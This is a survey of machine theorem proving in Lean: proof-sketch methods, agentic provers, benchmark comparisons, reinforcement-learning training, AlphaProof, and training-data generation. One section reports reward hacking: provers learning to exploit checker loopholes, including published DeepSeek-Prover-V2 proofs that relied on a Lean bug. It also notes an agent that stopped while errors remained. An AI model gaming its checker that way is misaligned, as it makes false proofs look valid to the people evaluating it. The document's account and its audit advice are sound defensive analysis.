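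On the miniF2F test problems, the automatic prover alone solved 20.9%. With up to 100 sketches per problem, it solved 39.3% when people had written the informal proofs and 38.9% when the largest Minerva model had. When Jiang, Welleck and colleagues removed the informal proofs, the rate fell to 34.0%. When they had Codex write complete proofs, with no gaps for the automatic prover to fill, it fell to 30.3%, so leaving details to the prover mattered more than having an informal proof.

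The drafts didn't have to be correct. The same group read 50 Minerva drafts that had led to valid formal proofs and found 21 flawed, including five that were nonsense. In 13 of the 21 cases, the sketch mostly didn't follow the draft, and the automatic prover found the proof by itself. In the other eight, Codex skipped or corrected the bad steps. A formal proof built from a draft therefore doesn't show that the draft is correct.

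### Better gap-fillers, and gaps inside gaps

The method did worse at first in Lean, which had no equivalent of Sledgehammer. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites two Lean versions that solved at most 28% and 31% of miniF2F. The paper's own version, DSP+, uses one general model to write the drafts and another to write the sketches. BFS-Prover, the tactic-by-tactic Lean prover, then fills the gaps together with Lean's search tactic Aesop. The sketch names the hypotheses that each gap is likely to need, because irrelevant ones make the search harder. If a line of the sketch contains an error, the program removes the line or replaces it with `sorry`, and keeps as much of the rest as it can.

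DSP+ solved 79.5% of miniF2F with 1,024 runs per problem, and 80.7% with a stronger drafting model. Kimina-Prover-Preview, a 72-billion-parameter model trained specifically for Lean, had solved 80.74% with 8,192 attempts. One DSP+ run includes a draft, a sketch and up to eight searches on each gap, so runs and attempts aren't comparable, but Cao and colleagues report that DSP+ used fewer tokens than Kimina-Prover. They did no training of their own, although DSP+ uses BFS-Prover, which was specially trained.

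If a gap is too hard, a program can treat it as a new theorem. Ren and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, a general model, outline a proof as a series of `have` statements, each ending in `sorry`. A seven-billion-parameter prover then attempted each statement separately, with the earlier ones available as hypotheses. When it had proved them all, the program assembled the complete proof. The team then used such proofs to train DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the model whose scores appear above, to write both plan and details in one pass.

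*Hilbert* (2025) presents a system that recursively splits problems as it solves them. In one example, from a 2002 American school competition, the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is an integer k. The first three fractions add up to 41/42, so 41n + 42 = 42nk. Hilbert put the rewriting of the sum and the claim that k must be 1 in separate lemmas. Goedel-Prover-V2, a specialized whole-proof model, could then finish the proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had failed on this problem in more than 8,000 attempts.

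### Lemmas that survive a failed attempt

Under pass@N, each attempt starts from scratch, so if an attempt proves nine facts out of ten, all nine are lost. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a Lean prover that writes its intermediate facts as separate lemmas above the main theorem instead of as `have` statements inside it. Lean checks each lemma independently, so the prover can keep the ones that hold even when the final step fails, and combine lemmas from different attempts. This breaks the independence that the pass@N formula assumes, since a lemma from the third attempt may make the fortieth succeed.

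*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) turned this into an interactive process. The model reasons in prose, submits one lemma at a time to Lean, and keeps each accepted lemma in memory. Between submissions, it can search the library by meaning or run Python, for instance to test a guess on numbers. The process ends when Lean accepts the main theorem or the model reaches its limit on turns or text length.

Aristotle, another Lean prover, also builds its proofs from many lemmas. For the 2025 IMO, according to *Aristotle* (2025), people translated only the problem statements into Lean, and the system formulated the lemmas itself. For problems that ask for an unknown number, a language model with basic programming tools first proposed candidate answers. Aristotle solved five of the six problems. Because Lean checks that the lemmas imply the main theorem, a mistranslated lemma is useless but does little damage,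 while a mistranslated main theorem would make the whole proof pointless.

### A general model with Lean as a tool

Hilbert, Seed-Prover and Aristotle each contain a model trained to write Lean. Ax-Prover, Numina-Lean-Agent and LEAP instead give tools to general models without this special training.

Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ax-Prover* that specialized models become outdated as Mathlib changes. In their tests, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released on April 30, 2025, used a lemma name that Mathlib had deprecated on March 3. A general model with a search tool can look up the current name. Ax-Prover's proving agent finds each `sorry` in a file, outlines a proof in prose, and turns the outline into `have` statements that end in `sorry`. It then fills these in one at a time, and can inspect the goal, search Mathlib and read Lean's errors while it works. This gives the agent back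 the access to the proof state that was lost with whole-proof generation. A separate verifier agent compiles the result, because the proving agent sometimes stops while errors remain. In one case, a cryptography researcher used the system to formalize a recent result in two days on a laptop and found a subtle gap in the written argument.

*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) imposes more structure, an idea taken from the blueprints that people use to coordinate large formalizations. The model first tries to prove a theorem directly, revising after each error. If that fails, it writes a plan in prose and a Lean sketch that proves the theorem from new lemmas. Only the lemmas may contain `sorry`. LEAP then repeats the process on each lemma.

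LEAP stores goals, plans and lemmas in one graph. A goal may have several alternative plans, and only one has to succeed. For a plan to succeed, LEAP must prove every lemma it needs. If two plans need the same lemma, LEAP proves it once. When Kung and colleagues disabled this sharing, the solve rate on their benchmark of 60 olympiad-style problems fell from 70% to 57%.

Lean can't check whether a plan makes progress. While working on a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition, an undergraduate contest in North America, the agent LEAP had to show that two sets of permutations have the same size. It unfolded the definitions in one lemma and folded them back in the next, which returned it to its original goal. Lean accepted this because a statement implies itself. LEAP therefore has a language model review each plan and reject those that don't simplify the goal. LEAP solved this problem in two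 runs with the reviewer and failed in eight without it. Kung and colleagues ran this comparison on only one problem, chosen because it was among the hardest.

Numina-Lean-Agent gives a general coding agent more freedom and keeps no such graph. It, LEAP and Axiom's prover each solved all twelve Putnam problems from 2025. The reported total running times were 822 minutes for LEAP, 2,682 for Axiom's prover and 3,889 for Numina-Lean-Agent, but the systems ran different models, and Numina-Lean-Agent spent over half its time on the permutation problem.

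### Do specially trained provers still win?

Kung and colleagues tested several kinds of prover on Lean-IMO-Bench, a benchmark of 60 problems split into a Basic and an Advanced half. Lean experts formalized the statements by hand.

| System | Basic | Advanced | Overall | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B (specialized) | 10.0% | 0% | 5% | 128 attempts |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone (general) | 20.0% | 3.3% | 12% | 128 attempts |
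| Hilbert (Goedel-Prover-V2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 36.6% | 6.6% | 22% | 2 runs |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.3% | 23.3% | 33% | 2 runs |
| Aristotle (specialized parts) | 76.7% | 20.0% | 48% | 2 runs |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.7% | 43.3% | 60% | 2 runs |
| LEAP with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 56.7% | 70% | 2 runs |

Kung and colleagues write that LEAP raised the solve rate of general models "from under 10% to 70%", but the starting figure is too low for what the table measures. Gemini solved 7 of the 60 problems (12%) in 128 attempts, and its solve rate is under 10% only for the average single attempt. The 48% reported for Aristotle, the specialized system, matches the table. The group designed both LEAP and the benchmark, and most of its members work at Google, which also makes Gemini.

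The budgets also differ. An attempt is one written proof, while a run of LEAP can involve a great many model calls, and LEAP used about 10 million tokens on the permutation problem alone. Two runs of Aristotle, a proprietary system, are a different amount of work again. The closest to a controlled test compared LEAP with Numina-Lean-Agent on the same model, with two runs each. LEAP scored 70% and Numina-Lean-Agent 33%. But Kung and colleagues had to adapt Numina's software to Gemini, and it did much better in its usual configuration with Claude.

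A smaller experiment in the same paper is more convincing than the headline result because the better score came from the smaller sampling budget. Gemini solved 36.6% of the Basic problems with one attempt at each and up to 20 revisions in response to Lean's errors, compared with 20.0% with 128 independent attempts. Gemini, a general model, could use the feedback, but the specialized Goedel-Prover-V2 could not, and its score fell from 10.0% to 6.6% under the same change.

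General models have their clearest lead in fields that Mathlib doesn't cover. Srinivasan and Patawar tested provers on combinatorics on words, the study of patterns in sequences of letters. They wrote a small Lean library for the field and 90 theorems to prove. Specialized provers solved between 1.1% and 8.9% of the theorems, a general model without tools solved 58.9%, and their own agent LAMP, which can look up the new definitions, solved 96.7%. LAMP's result comes from a test its developers wrote, and they concede that it is less competitive on general mathematics. But a difference in budgets probably can't explain the fifty-point gap between the general model without tools and the best specialized prover.

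On competition problems, the evidence on whether general models outperform specialized ones is mixed. Nabi and colleagues found that specialized training on Lean gave the models they tested a large advantage on miniF2F. Kung and colleagues themselves cite two benchmarks from 2026, FormalProofBench and TaoBench, on which general models often do worse than specialized ones. Breen and colleagues claim first place for Ax-Prover on public benchmarks only among provers with no training in the domain, so trained systems may score higher. LEAP solved all nine of the Erdős problems (questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős) that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which includes a specialized model, had solved. But Kung and colleagues chose those nine because AlphaProof Nexus had solved them, so the result can't show which system would solve more of the full list.

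Differences in age and size also distort these comparisons. Goedel-Prover-V2 has 32 billion parameters and learned from a fixed version of Mathlib, while its rivals are among the largest commercial models. A fairer test would give a specialized model of similar size the same tools and number of tokens. Jiang and colleagues add in their survey that researchers should record any human help. Kung and colleagues suggest that a general model for planning and a specialized one for individual steps might work best together, but they did not test this. Hilbert, a combination of that kind in their table, scored 22%, well below LEAP even when LEAP ran without its shared lemmas.

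## How do provers improve by training on proofs the checker has accepted?

Specialized provers first learn from human proofs, which are scarce. One recent extraction from Mathlib yielded about 287,000 proof steps, far less data than general models learn from. But any proof the checker accepts can become a training example, so a prover can produce its own training data.

### Expert iteration

Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, trained a Lean prover this way, using an idea from game-playing programs called expert iteration. They began with a model θ₀, trained on human proof steps, and a set of formal statements. Each round then had four steps:

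1. Search for a proof of every statement with the current model, θₖ.
2. Keep the searches that found an accepted proof and drop the rest.
3. Pool the steps of all proofs found so far with the human proof steps, and remove duplicates.
4. Train a fresh copy of θ₀ on the pool to get θₖ₊₁, and return to step 1.

In the search for a proof of `even_plus_even`, the model gave `exists w1 + w2` a probability of only 0.3, and one round of training on the finished proof raises it. The same search left the goal `2 * w1 + 2 * w2 = 2 * w1` unproved. The critic in this system predicts how long the rest of the proof will be, and it is trained to predict an infinite length for unproved goals like this one. Some of these labels are wrong, as in the experiment with crude labels by Lample and colleagues. Searches that find no proof are not used to train either the model or the critic.

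After eight rounds of proof search and retraining on about 25,000 Mathlib statements, the share of held-out Mathlib theorems that the prover solved on a single attempt rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. Polu and colleagues estimated that spending the same computing on more searches with the unchanged model would have helped far less. The gains shrank with each round, and the success rate grew roughly as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

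The quality of the examples matters too. In *Lean-STaR* (2024), a model trained by expert iteration on pairs of proof states and tactics alone scored 43.0% on miniF2F. A version that also wrote brief reasoning before each tactic scored 45.4%.

Expert iteration stalls when every remaining statement is too hard. Suppose the prover makes eight attempts at each statement in every round, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving a particular statement on each attempt. It will take 1,250 rounds on average to find the first proof of that statement. If all the unsolved statements are this hard, each round finds only proofs of theorems the prover can already prove, and the next model is hardly better than the last.

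A prover that trains on its own accepted proofs gets no new training data from theorems it can't prove. Game-playing programs avoid this problem by playing against copies of themselves, so the opponent is always about equally strong and one side wins most games. Theorems don't adjust to the prover's strength, so Polu and colleagues supplied statements of widely varying difficulty, some generated by a program and some collected by hand. Training on proofs of the easier ones improved the model enough to prove harder ones.

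### Learning from failures

Reinforcement learning also uses the attempts that fail. Write π(Y | x) for the probability that the model writes proof Y when given theorem x, and let the reward r(Y) be 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. The aim is to raise the average reward, which here is the success rate. The policy-gradient method does so by changing the model's parameters in the direction

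average over sampled proofs of (r(Y) − b) · ∇ log π(Y | x)

The second factor is the direction that makes Y more likely, and b is a baseline, usually the average reward. The update makes proofs that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely. With b = 0, only accepted proofs affect the model, much as in expert iteration.

Many provers use a variant called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It samples a group of attempts at the same theorem and gives attempt i the weight

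Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If Lean accepts two of eight attempts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted proof gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model.

When all eight attempts at a theorem fail, every reward equals the mean, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Plain reinforcement learning therefore fails to learn from the same theorems as expert iteration. The model also learns nothing from theorems it always proves, so Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, kept only the problems their model solved in one to five of eight attempts.

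The gains from this kind of training are often small. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2025) rewarded their model when Lean accepted a whole proof. In a later comparison with 32 attempts per problem, reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 46.2% to 48% on miniF2F and from 14.3% to 16% on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems. Adding a tree search at test time helped more than the training had, raising the scores to 55.0% and 21.5%. Leang and colleagues also report only modest gains, and suggest that their earlier training on accepted proofs, ordered from easy to hard, had left little to improve.

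### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined reinforcement learning with tree search on a much larger scale. The company announced the system in July 2024, after it helped earn a silver-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and published the method in *Nature* in November 2025.

AlphaProof's training problems came from a Gemini model that DeepMind had trained to translate mathematical problems into Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the model started from about one million informal problems. Nature Asia (2025) reports 80 million formal statements, so if both figures describe the same collection, there were many formal versions per problem. Some of these translations were surely wrong, but a wrong translation is still a precise statement, and AlphaProof could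 learn from it even if it was false, because it tried both to prove and to disprove each statement.

AlphaProof's network is an encoder-decoder transformer, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), a small-scale reconstruction based on the *Nature* paper, describes the method's parts. An actor, which proposes tactics, and a critic guide a tree search much like HyperTree Proof Search, but AlphaProof samples tactics and scores proofs differently. It can request new tactics for a state it has already explored, so it isn't limited to the actor's first suggestions. The reward is minus the depth of the finished proof tree, which is the length of its longest branch. If the first tactic splits the goal into two subgoals, proved by chains of three and five steps, the proof has nine steps but a depth of six, so the reward is −6. A single chain of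 nine steps would earn −9, so the reward favours proofs that split a problem into independent parts.

A component called the matchmaker decides which theorems the prover attempts. After several attempts at a theorem, the matchmaker lowers its priority if the prover has either always or never proved it. Most of the computing then goes to theorems at the edge of the prover's ability, for the same reason that Leang and colleagues filtered their problems. The replay buffer stores successful proofs. The actor learns to predict the tactics in these proofs, and the critic learns to predict the remaining depth of the proof at each state.

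DeepMind ran this loop for weeks before the olympiad. Kripner and Straka's version used less than a ten-thousandth as much computing and solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems. They estimate that AlphaProof used roughly 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in total, about ten times their estimate for pre-training the open language models that BFS-Prover and similar systems start from. These totals are rough because they converted them from reported hardware and estimated the hardware where developers had not disclosed it.

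The small version beat HyperTree Proof Search's 41.0% with about one ninetieth of the computing. It also used newer data and a different version of the benchmark, so the search method alone can't account for the gain. Kripner and Straka could run only one controlled test of a search technique. The actor often proposed the same tactic several times, which left fewer distinct choices at 32% of the states in one run. Forcing it to vary the first word of each tactic raised the success rate by two percentage points when the search was short. They also removed unnecessary tactics from finished proofs before training on them, which shortened 59% of the proofs longer than one step.

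### Training on a single hard problem

When AlphaProof couldn't solve an olympiad problem, it had no accepted proof of that problem to train on. DeepMind used test-time reinforcement learning to keep training the system during the contest. AlphaProof generated variations of the problem, tried to prove them, and trained on the proofs it found until it could solve the original.

Some variations are much easier than the original. According to a post by Jason Rute (2024) on the Lean community's forum, Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind said in a podcast that the system might try a statement only for even numbers, only for rational numbers, or only for numbers below some bound. Proofs of these give the network practice with the definitions and lemmas that the full problem needs, and may show it part of the argument.

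The method is slow. The combined systems solved one olympiad problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, whereas human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Training also has to restart for each new problem, so the method makes most sense for a theorem that someone particularly wants to prove. Kimina-Prover later gained a similar extension, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026).

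Test-time training also blurs the line between training and evaluation. In the same forum thread, Rute suggested that the published DeepSeek-Prover scores might partly reflect repeated attempts at the same problems during reinforcement learning, though he hadn't checked the details and conceded that he might be too cynical. Even if he is wrong about those scores, the blurring makes search budgets still harder to compare.

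### What later provers added

The whole-proof systems of 2025 still rewarded proofs that Lean accepted, but changed other parts of the training. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was first trained on proofs assembled from separately proved `have` statements, which presumably let it succeed during reinforcement learning on some theorems it would otherwise always have failed. Kimina-Prover applied reinforcement learning to a model that reasons at length in prose before it writes Lean. Its developers also built a server, now used by other groups, that checks many proofs in parallel.

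Goedel-Prover-V2 combined expert iteration with reinforcement learning, and its developers generated easier and harder versions of problems to fill gaps in difficulty. They also trained a separate mode in which the model reads Lean's errors and corrects its proof. The model reached 88.1% on miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem. The correction mode doesn't seem to help everywhere, since the model's score fell when Kung and colleagues let it revise its proofs of olympiad problems.

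According to a survey by Jiang and colleagues, Seed-Prover 1.5 extended the training to whole sessions in which the model uses tools. Its reward therefore depends on both the Lean code the model writes and decisions such as when to submit a lemma or search the library.

The speed of proof checking limits all of these systems. Leang and colleagues saved time by skipping the check for part of their data. Their trained model wrote one proof for each of many altered statements, and they tested only whether the proof addressed the right statement. Lean accepted 87.8% of a random sample of 2,000 of these proofs. Their four-billion-parameter model still solved 86.1% of miniF2F with 32 attempts, against 82.4% for the far larger DeepSeek-Prover-V2, so some flawed training examples are evidently tolerable. Errors in a reinforcement learning reward are more harmful, because the model is trained to get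 more of whatever the reward accepts.

### Rewarding single steps

A single verdict on a whole proof doesn't show the model which step was wrong, but Lean also reports which tactics ran without errors. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used these reports to give each tactic its own reward, called a process reward. Every tactic in an accepted proof gets 1. In a rejected proof, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones get −0.1. The method subtracts the group's average success rate from each reward and adds the result to the usual GRPO weight, but only at the first token of each tactic, where the model chooses what kind of step to take.

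The model still learns from a group of attempts that all fail. The average success rate in such a group is zero, so steps with errors get twice the penalty of valid steps.

A step that Lean accepts can still be a mistake. In the failed proof of `even_plus_even` that starts from `exists w1`, the larger penalty falls on `rw [Nat.mul_add]`, where Lean reports the first error, although the mistake was choosing `w1` as the witness.

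Kim and Yun tested training with process rewards on two provers with seven billion parameters. With 64 attempts per problem, STP-Lean solved 56.7% of miniF2F before reinforcement learning and 59.2% after training with process rewards, a difference of six problems. Training on whole-proof verdicts alone gained about half as much. For the other prover, process rewards beat whole-proof verdicts by only 0.4 points, no more than the variation between test runs. STP-Lean's ProofNet score at 64 attempts didn't improve.

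Controlled tests raise a further doubt about how the method works. When valid and faulty steps in failed proofs received the same penalty, STP-Lean solved 58.7% of miniF2F with 64 attempts, and with 32 attempts it did slightly better than the full method. Most of the gain on miniF2F therefore seems to come from another part of the method, perhaps the extra weight on the first word of each tactic. Separate penalties for valid and faulty steps helped more on ProofNet.

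*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tried other detailed rewards. One based on the number of tactics helped slightly. Two others, which scored how powerful each tactic was and how many goals it closed, did slightly worse than rewarding only success or failure. The evidence for process rewards is therefore still weak, although Kim and Yun tested only models that write Lean without reasoning first, and the rewards might matter more in long attempts.

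### When the reward is "Lean accepts it"

"Lean accepts it" can refer to several different tests. During a search, a program usually asks an interactive session whether a tactic ran and whether any goals remain. This is quick but less strict than having the kernel check the finished proof from the beginning and then listing its axioms, and some outputs pass the first test but fail the second. Kripner and Straka found invalid proofs that their interactive Lean interface had accepted.

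*Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives a simple way to measure the damage. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong proofs that the test accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct proofs that it rejects. After GRPO subtracts the group average, the useful part of the reward shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Suppose the test accepts one wrong proof in 1,000 and rejects one correct proof in ten. Then J is about 0.9, and learning slows only a little. But on a theorem that the model correctly proves once in 10,000 attempts, more than nine in ten of the accepted outputs would be wrong. Expert iteration would store these wrong outputs as proofs and train the next model on them.

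This calculation treats the errors as random. A systematic error is worse, because the model can learn to produce the kind of output that triggers it. This can happen without any intention, because an output that the test wrongly accepts gets a high reward, and training then makes it more common. The same flaw may work on any theorem, so exploiting it raises the reward most on hard theorems, where the model has no real proofs. The result can look like a prover improving again after a stall.

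Flawed outputs of this kind have reached published results. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) identifies at least three claimed DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs, one on miniF2F and two on the Putnam benchmark, that depended on a Lean bug, since fixed. These proofs barely change the scores, but the paper warns that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. It recommends the strictest available checks during both training and final evaluation.

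A strict audit has several parts:

- **A fresh check.** The program writes the proof out as a self-contained file and has an up-to-date version of Lean check all of it, down to the kernel.
- **The right statement.** The theorem in the file must be exactly the one the prover was asked to prove.
- **The axioms.** The proof may depend only on an approved list, normally Lean's three standard axioms. This also catches any remaining `sorry`.
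- **No shortcuts around the kernel.** The audit rejects features that would require trust in more software than the kernel itself.

The Lean community now has a tool called comparator that makes checks of this kind. Kripner and Straka recheck every proof as standalone Lean code, and *Aristotle* describes a similar procedure that also records which lemmas the proof needed. Auditing every step of a search would take too much computing and isn't necessary. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), quick checks guide the search, but a task counts as solved only after a fresh check of the complete result. If the training reward comes from that last check, a mistake in a quick check wastes some computing but doesn't reward the model for a false proof.

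The same method works for proofs about software. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), the prover earns a reward for proving or refuting a claim about a program only if the result passes an acceptance test specified in advance. A claim it can neither prove nor refute gives no positive or negative training signal.

Rejecting correct proofs can also shape what a model learns. Kim and Yun stopped Lean after a fixed time and counted any proof it had not finished checking as a failure. A limit of five seconds gave the worst results, because even fairly simple proofs ran out of time. But limits of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes worked better than 30. They think the shorter limits taught the model to write short, conventional proofs, which helped on their benchmarks. A prover trained this way would probably do worse on theorems that need long computations.

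## Where do formal training problems and new lemmas come from?

Expert iteration and reinforcement learning produce new proofs, but both need formal statements to work on, and people have written few of them. Mathlib has well over two million lines. At a generous 40 tokens a line, that is about 100 million tokens. The base model for the first DeepSeek-Prover had trained on 120 billion tokens of mathematical text (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *DeepSeek-Prover*), more than a thousand times as many, and general models train on trillions.

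Libraries for other proof assistants add less training data than their size suggests, because each system has its own language and a Lean prover can't simply train on the others. Huch (2025), in *Size of lean/mathlib*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, names eight systems, including Lean, whose libraries exceed a million lines. Others in the thread point out that Mathlib's published theorem count includes statements that a program derived from existing theorems, for example by restating a fact about multiplication for addition.

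More proofs of the same theorems help only for a while. Leang and colleagues kept statements that the model proved in one to five of eight attempts. A statement that the model proves 30% of the time passes this filter in 93% of trials. At a success rate of 0.1% it passes in 0.8% of trials, and at 99% it almost never passes. As the prover improves, statements become too easy to pass the filter, and a fixed collection contains no new ones to replace them.

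### Translating contest problems in bulk

The web has far more informal problems than formal ones. Xin, Guo and colleagues collected 869,659 informal problems, mainly from school and undergraduate competitions, and had their model translate each into a Lean statement. They trained the model to do this on Mathlib's formal statements paired with GPT-4's English translations.

Many of the translations were poor, so the group applied two filters. In one, the model graded each statement and the program discarded those rated "fair" or "poor", which removed many trivial ones. The other was meant to remove statements with contradictory hypotheses, since any conclusion can be proved from a contradiction. For example, one translated problem assumed that z² = −1 for every complex number z, and setting z = 1 gives 1 = −1. To detect such cases, the model tried to prove `False` from the hypotheses alone,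 and if it succeeded, the program discarded the statement. This filter misses contradictions that the model can't prove.

The filters left 712,073 statements, and at least 20% of them were still incorrect. A prover could waste its whole budget on a false statement, so the program searched for proofs of each statement and its negation at the same time, and stopped both searches when either succeeded. AlphaProof handled its wrong translations similarly. After several rounds of translating, proving and retraining, the collection held eight million statements with proofs, or about nine for every source problem.

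The resulting prover solved 46.3% of the miniF2F test problems with 64 attempts per problem, while GPT-4 solved 23.0%. The two models differ in much more than this training data, so the gap is only a loose upper limit on what the data contributed.

Lean Workbook, also from 2024, drew on the Art of Problem Solving forum, where students discuss contest problems. *FormaRL* (2025) reports that it contains 25,200 pairs of informal and formal statements after filtering, most of them elementary, though larger versions have been released. *FMC* (2025) describes a pipeline modelled on Lean Workbook's. A model translates the problem into Lean, Lean checks that the result is well formed, and a model translates it back into English. The pipeline keeps the formal statement if the English version matches the original problem. If either check fails, the model gets the error and tries again.

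*CriticLean* (2025) introduced FineLeanCorpus, which is much larger at 285,957 problems, 36,033 of them with a difficulty rating above 5. Its developers say its problems are spread over several difficulty levels, whereas Lean Workbook's cluster around one. These totals aren't enough to rank the collections because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, a published size may count repositories, statements, proofs or other units. They ask that any comparison name both the unit and the release.

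Careful checking keeps a collection of formal problems small. *Lean-GAP* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) formalized 430 exercises from a standard graduate algebra textbook. Software could do most of the translation, but people still had to check closely that each formal statement matched its exercise, and this took the most labour.

### Mutating theorems that already exist

A program can also make new formal statements from existing ones, without using any English text. *Alchemy* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) took each Mathlib theorem and tested which other theorems could rewrite part of it or supply one of its hypotheses. For example, rewriting the first hypothesis of `even_plus_even` with the rule that a is even exactly when 2 divides a gives a new theorem, that if 2 divides a and b is even, then a + b is even. To prove it, a `have` step turns "2 divides a" back into "a is even", and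 the original proof then applies. Lean checks the result.

This method turned 110,657 theorems into 6,326,649 in several days on ordinary processors. Training on the enlarged collection raised the success rate by 4.70 percentage points on a LeanDojo test whose proofs need at least one lemma absent from training, and by 2.47 points on miniF2F. These gains are modest for a 57-fold increase in theorems. Each new theorem is one step away from an old one, and the extra proof steps are mostly uses of `rw` and `apply`, which a prover needs anyway.

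Leang and colleagues used a language model for the mutations. They started with about 800,000 statements that had Lean-checked proofs and asked the model for five variants of each: a simplification, a generalization, a useful lemma, one step of the proof, and a reformulation. The variants that passed a light check, along with proofs saved from reinforcement learning, brought the corpus to about two million. These variants can differ more from the original than Alchemy's can, but they are not guaranteed to be true.

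### A conjecturer and a prover

Mutation produces statements without regard to how hard they are for the prover. In self-play, one model proposes statements and another, or the same one in a second role, tries to prove them, and each provides training data for the other. Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma's STP, from 2025, does this in Lean and Isabelle. The conjecturer is given an existing theorem and its proof, and proposes a related statement. The prover makes a fixed number of attempts, and the conjecture's score is the share of attempts that the proof assistant accepts.

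Suppose the prover makes 16 attempts and the program keeps conjectures with between one and four successes. With invented results, four conjectures about even numbers would fare like this:

| Conjecture | Accepted proofs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| If a is even, so is a + 0 | 16 of 16 | Too easy |
| The sum of two odd numbers is even | 3 of 16 | Kept |
| If a + b is even, so is a | 0 of 16 | Dropped (false) |
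| Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes | 0 of 16 | Dropped (Goldbach's conjecture, still open when Lean's library began) |

The conjecturer then trains on the kept statements, and the prover trains on the proofs. Once the prover can prove conjectures about sums of odd numbers in 12 of 16 attempts, they no longer qualify, so the conjecturer's target gets harder as the prover improves. STP also removes statements whose proofs are very short compared with the statements, because a model can make a trivial fact look difficult by writing it in a complicated way.

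A false conjecture gets the same score as a true one that is too hard for the prover, and the scoring discards most true conjectures near the limit of the prover's ability. If the prover succeeds on 1% of its attempts at a conjecture, all 16 attempts fail 85% of the time. Still, the approach kept improving past the point where expert iteration stalls. Dong and Ma reported that STP proved more than a quarter of Lean Workbook's statements, about twice the share that expert iteration reached.

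Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues presented in 2024, starts with only the axioms of a field, such as arithmetic or group theory. A single model learns to propose conjectures that are hard for it but provable, and to prove them. It also learns from failed proof searches, which usually derive other facts along the way. The program relabels each of these facts as a goal that the search reached. Minimo shows that a prover can generate its own curriculum, but it worked in small formal domains, far narrower than Mathlib, so it is unclear how far that curriculum can go.

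### Lemmas kept for later problems

Seed-Prover and LEAP keep their lemmas only while they work on one problem. Other systems also keep lemmas for future problems, which is called library learning. Jiang and colleagues suggest comparing such systems by what they retain and what evidence they require before reusing it.

LEGO-Prover, an Isabelle system, extracts reusable lemmas from parts of finished proofs and stores the ones Isabelle accepts. LeanAgent works through a series of Lean projects, updating a store of their theorems that it uses in later projects. DreamProver consolidates lemmas that arose in different problems. ProofEvolve stores schemas, more general patterns that can be used in many proofs, and adds a schema to its shared library only after the kernel has checked it. FormalEvolve stores candidate translations of a statement. Its admission test is weaker because a language model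 judges whether each candidate has the right meaning, and its developers checked only some of those judgements by hand.

A kernel check rejects false lemmas but not useless ones, and each useless lemma makes premise selection a little harder. A true lemma is worth keeping only if later proofs cite it, which is slow to measure and depends on which problems come next.

### Which conjectures are interesting?

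STP's score measures how difficult a conjecture is for one prover at a particular time. Mathematicians also want conjectures to be interesting, and researchers have tried to write programs that produce such conjectures since the 1980s, when Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, which proposed inequalities between numerical properties of graphs. Graffiti kept an inequality only if it held for every graph in its collection and gave a sharper bound for at least one of them than every inequality already kept. If it already had x ≤ y + 3, it would reject x ≤ y + 5. This rule removes redundant conjectures, but a conjecture that gives a sharper bound can still be uninteresting.

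More recent work leaves the judgement to people. In the method that Ju and Dong treat as pivotal, mathematicians who suspect that two quantities are related train a neural network to predict one from the other. If the prediction works, they examine which inputs mattered most, refine their guess and repeat. This led to a new relationship between algebraic and geometric properties of knots. In another case, researchers trained a simple classifier to sort elliptic curves, a family of cubic equations, by rank, which measures how plentiful their rational solutions are. When they investigated why it worked so well, they found an unexpected oscillating pattern, now called murmurations, that number theorists have since studied in depth. Both discoveries needed many examples and a person who could recognise a meaningful correlation. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-evolving systems,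 automate more of the search, but only where a scoring function can rate each candidate.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, doubt that a formula could do this job. In their view, a theorem becomes part of mathematics when people read, criticise and generalise it, and human attention limits how much of that can happen. They call OpenAI's release of 722 machine-written manuscripts in October 2026 "industrial pollution". That charge does not fit all machine results. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, cite two that mathematicians went on to build on, OpenAI's on the unit distance problem and Anthropic's on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. But a training loop needs a score within minutes, which is too soon to see whether mathematicians will build on a result.

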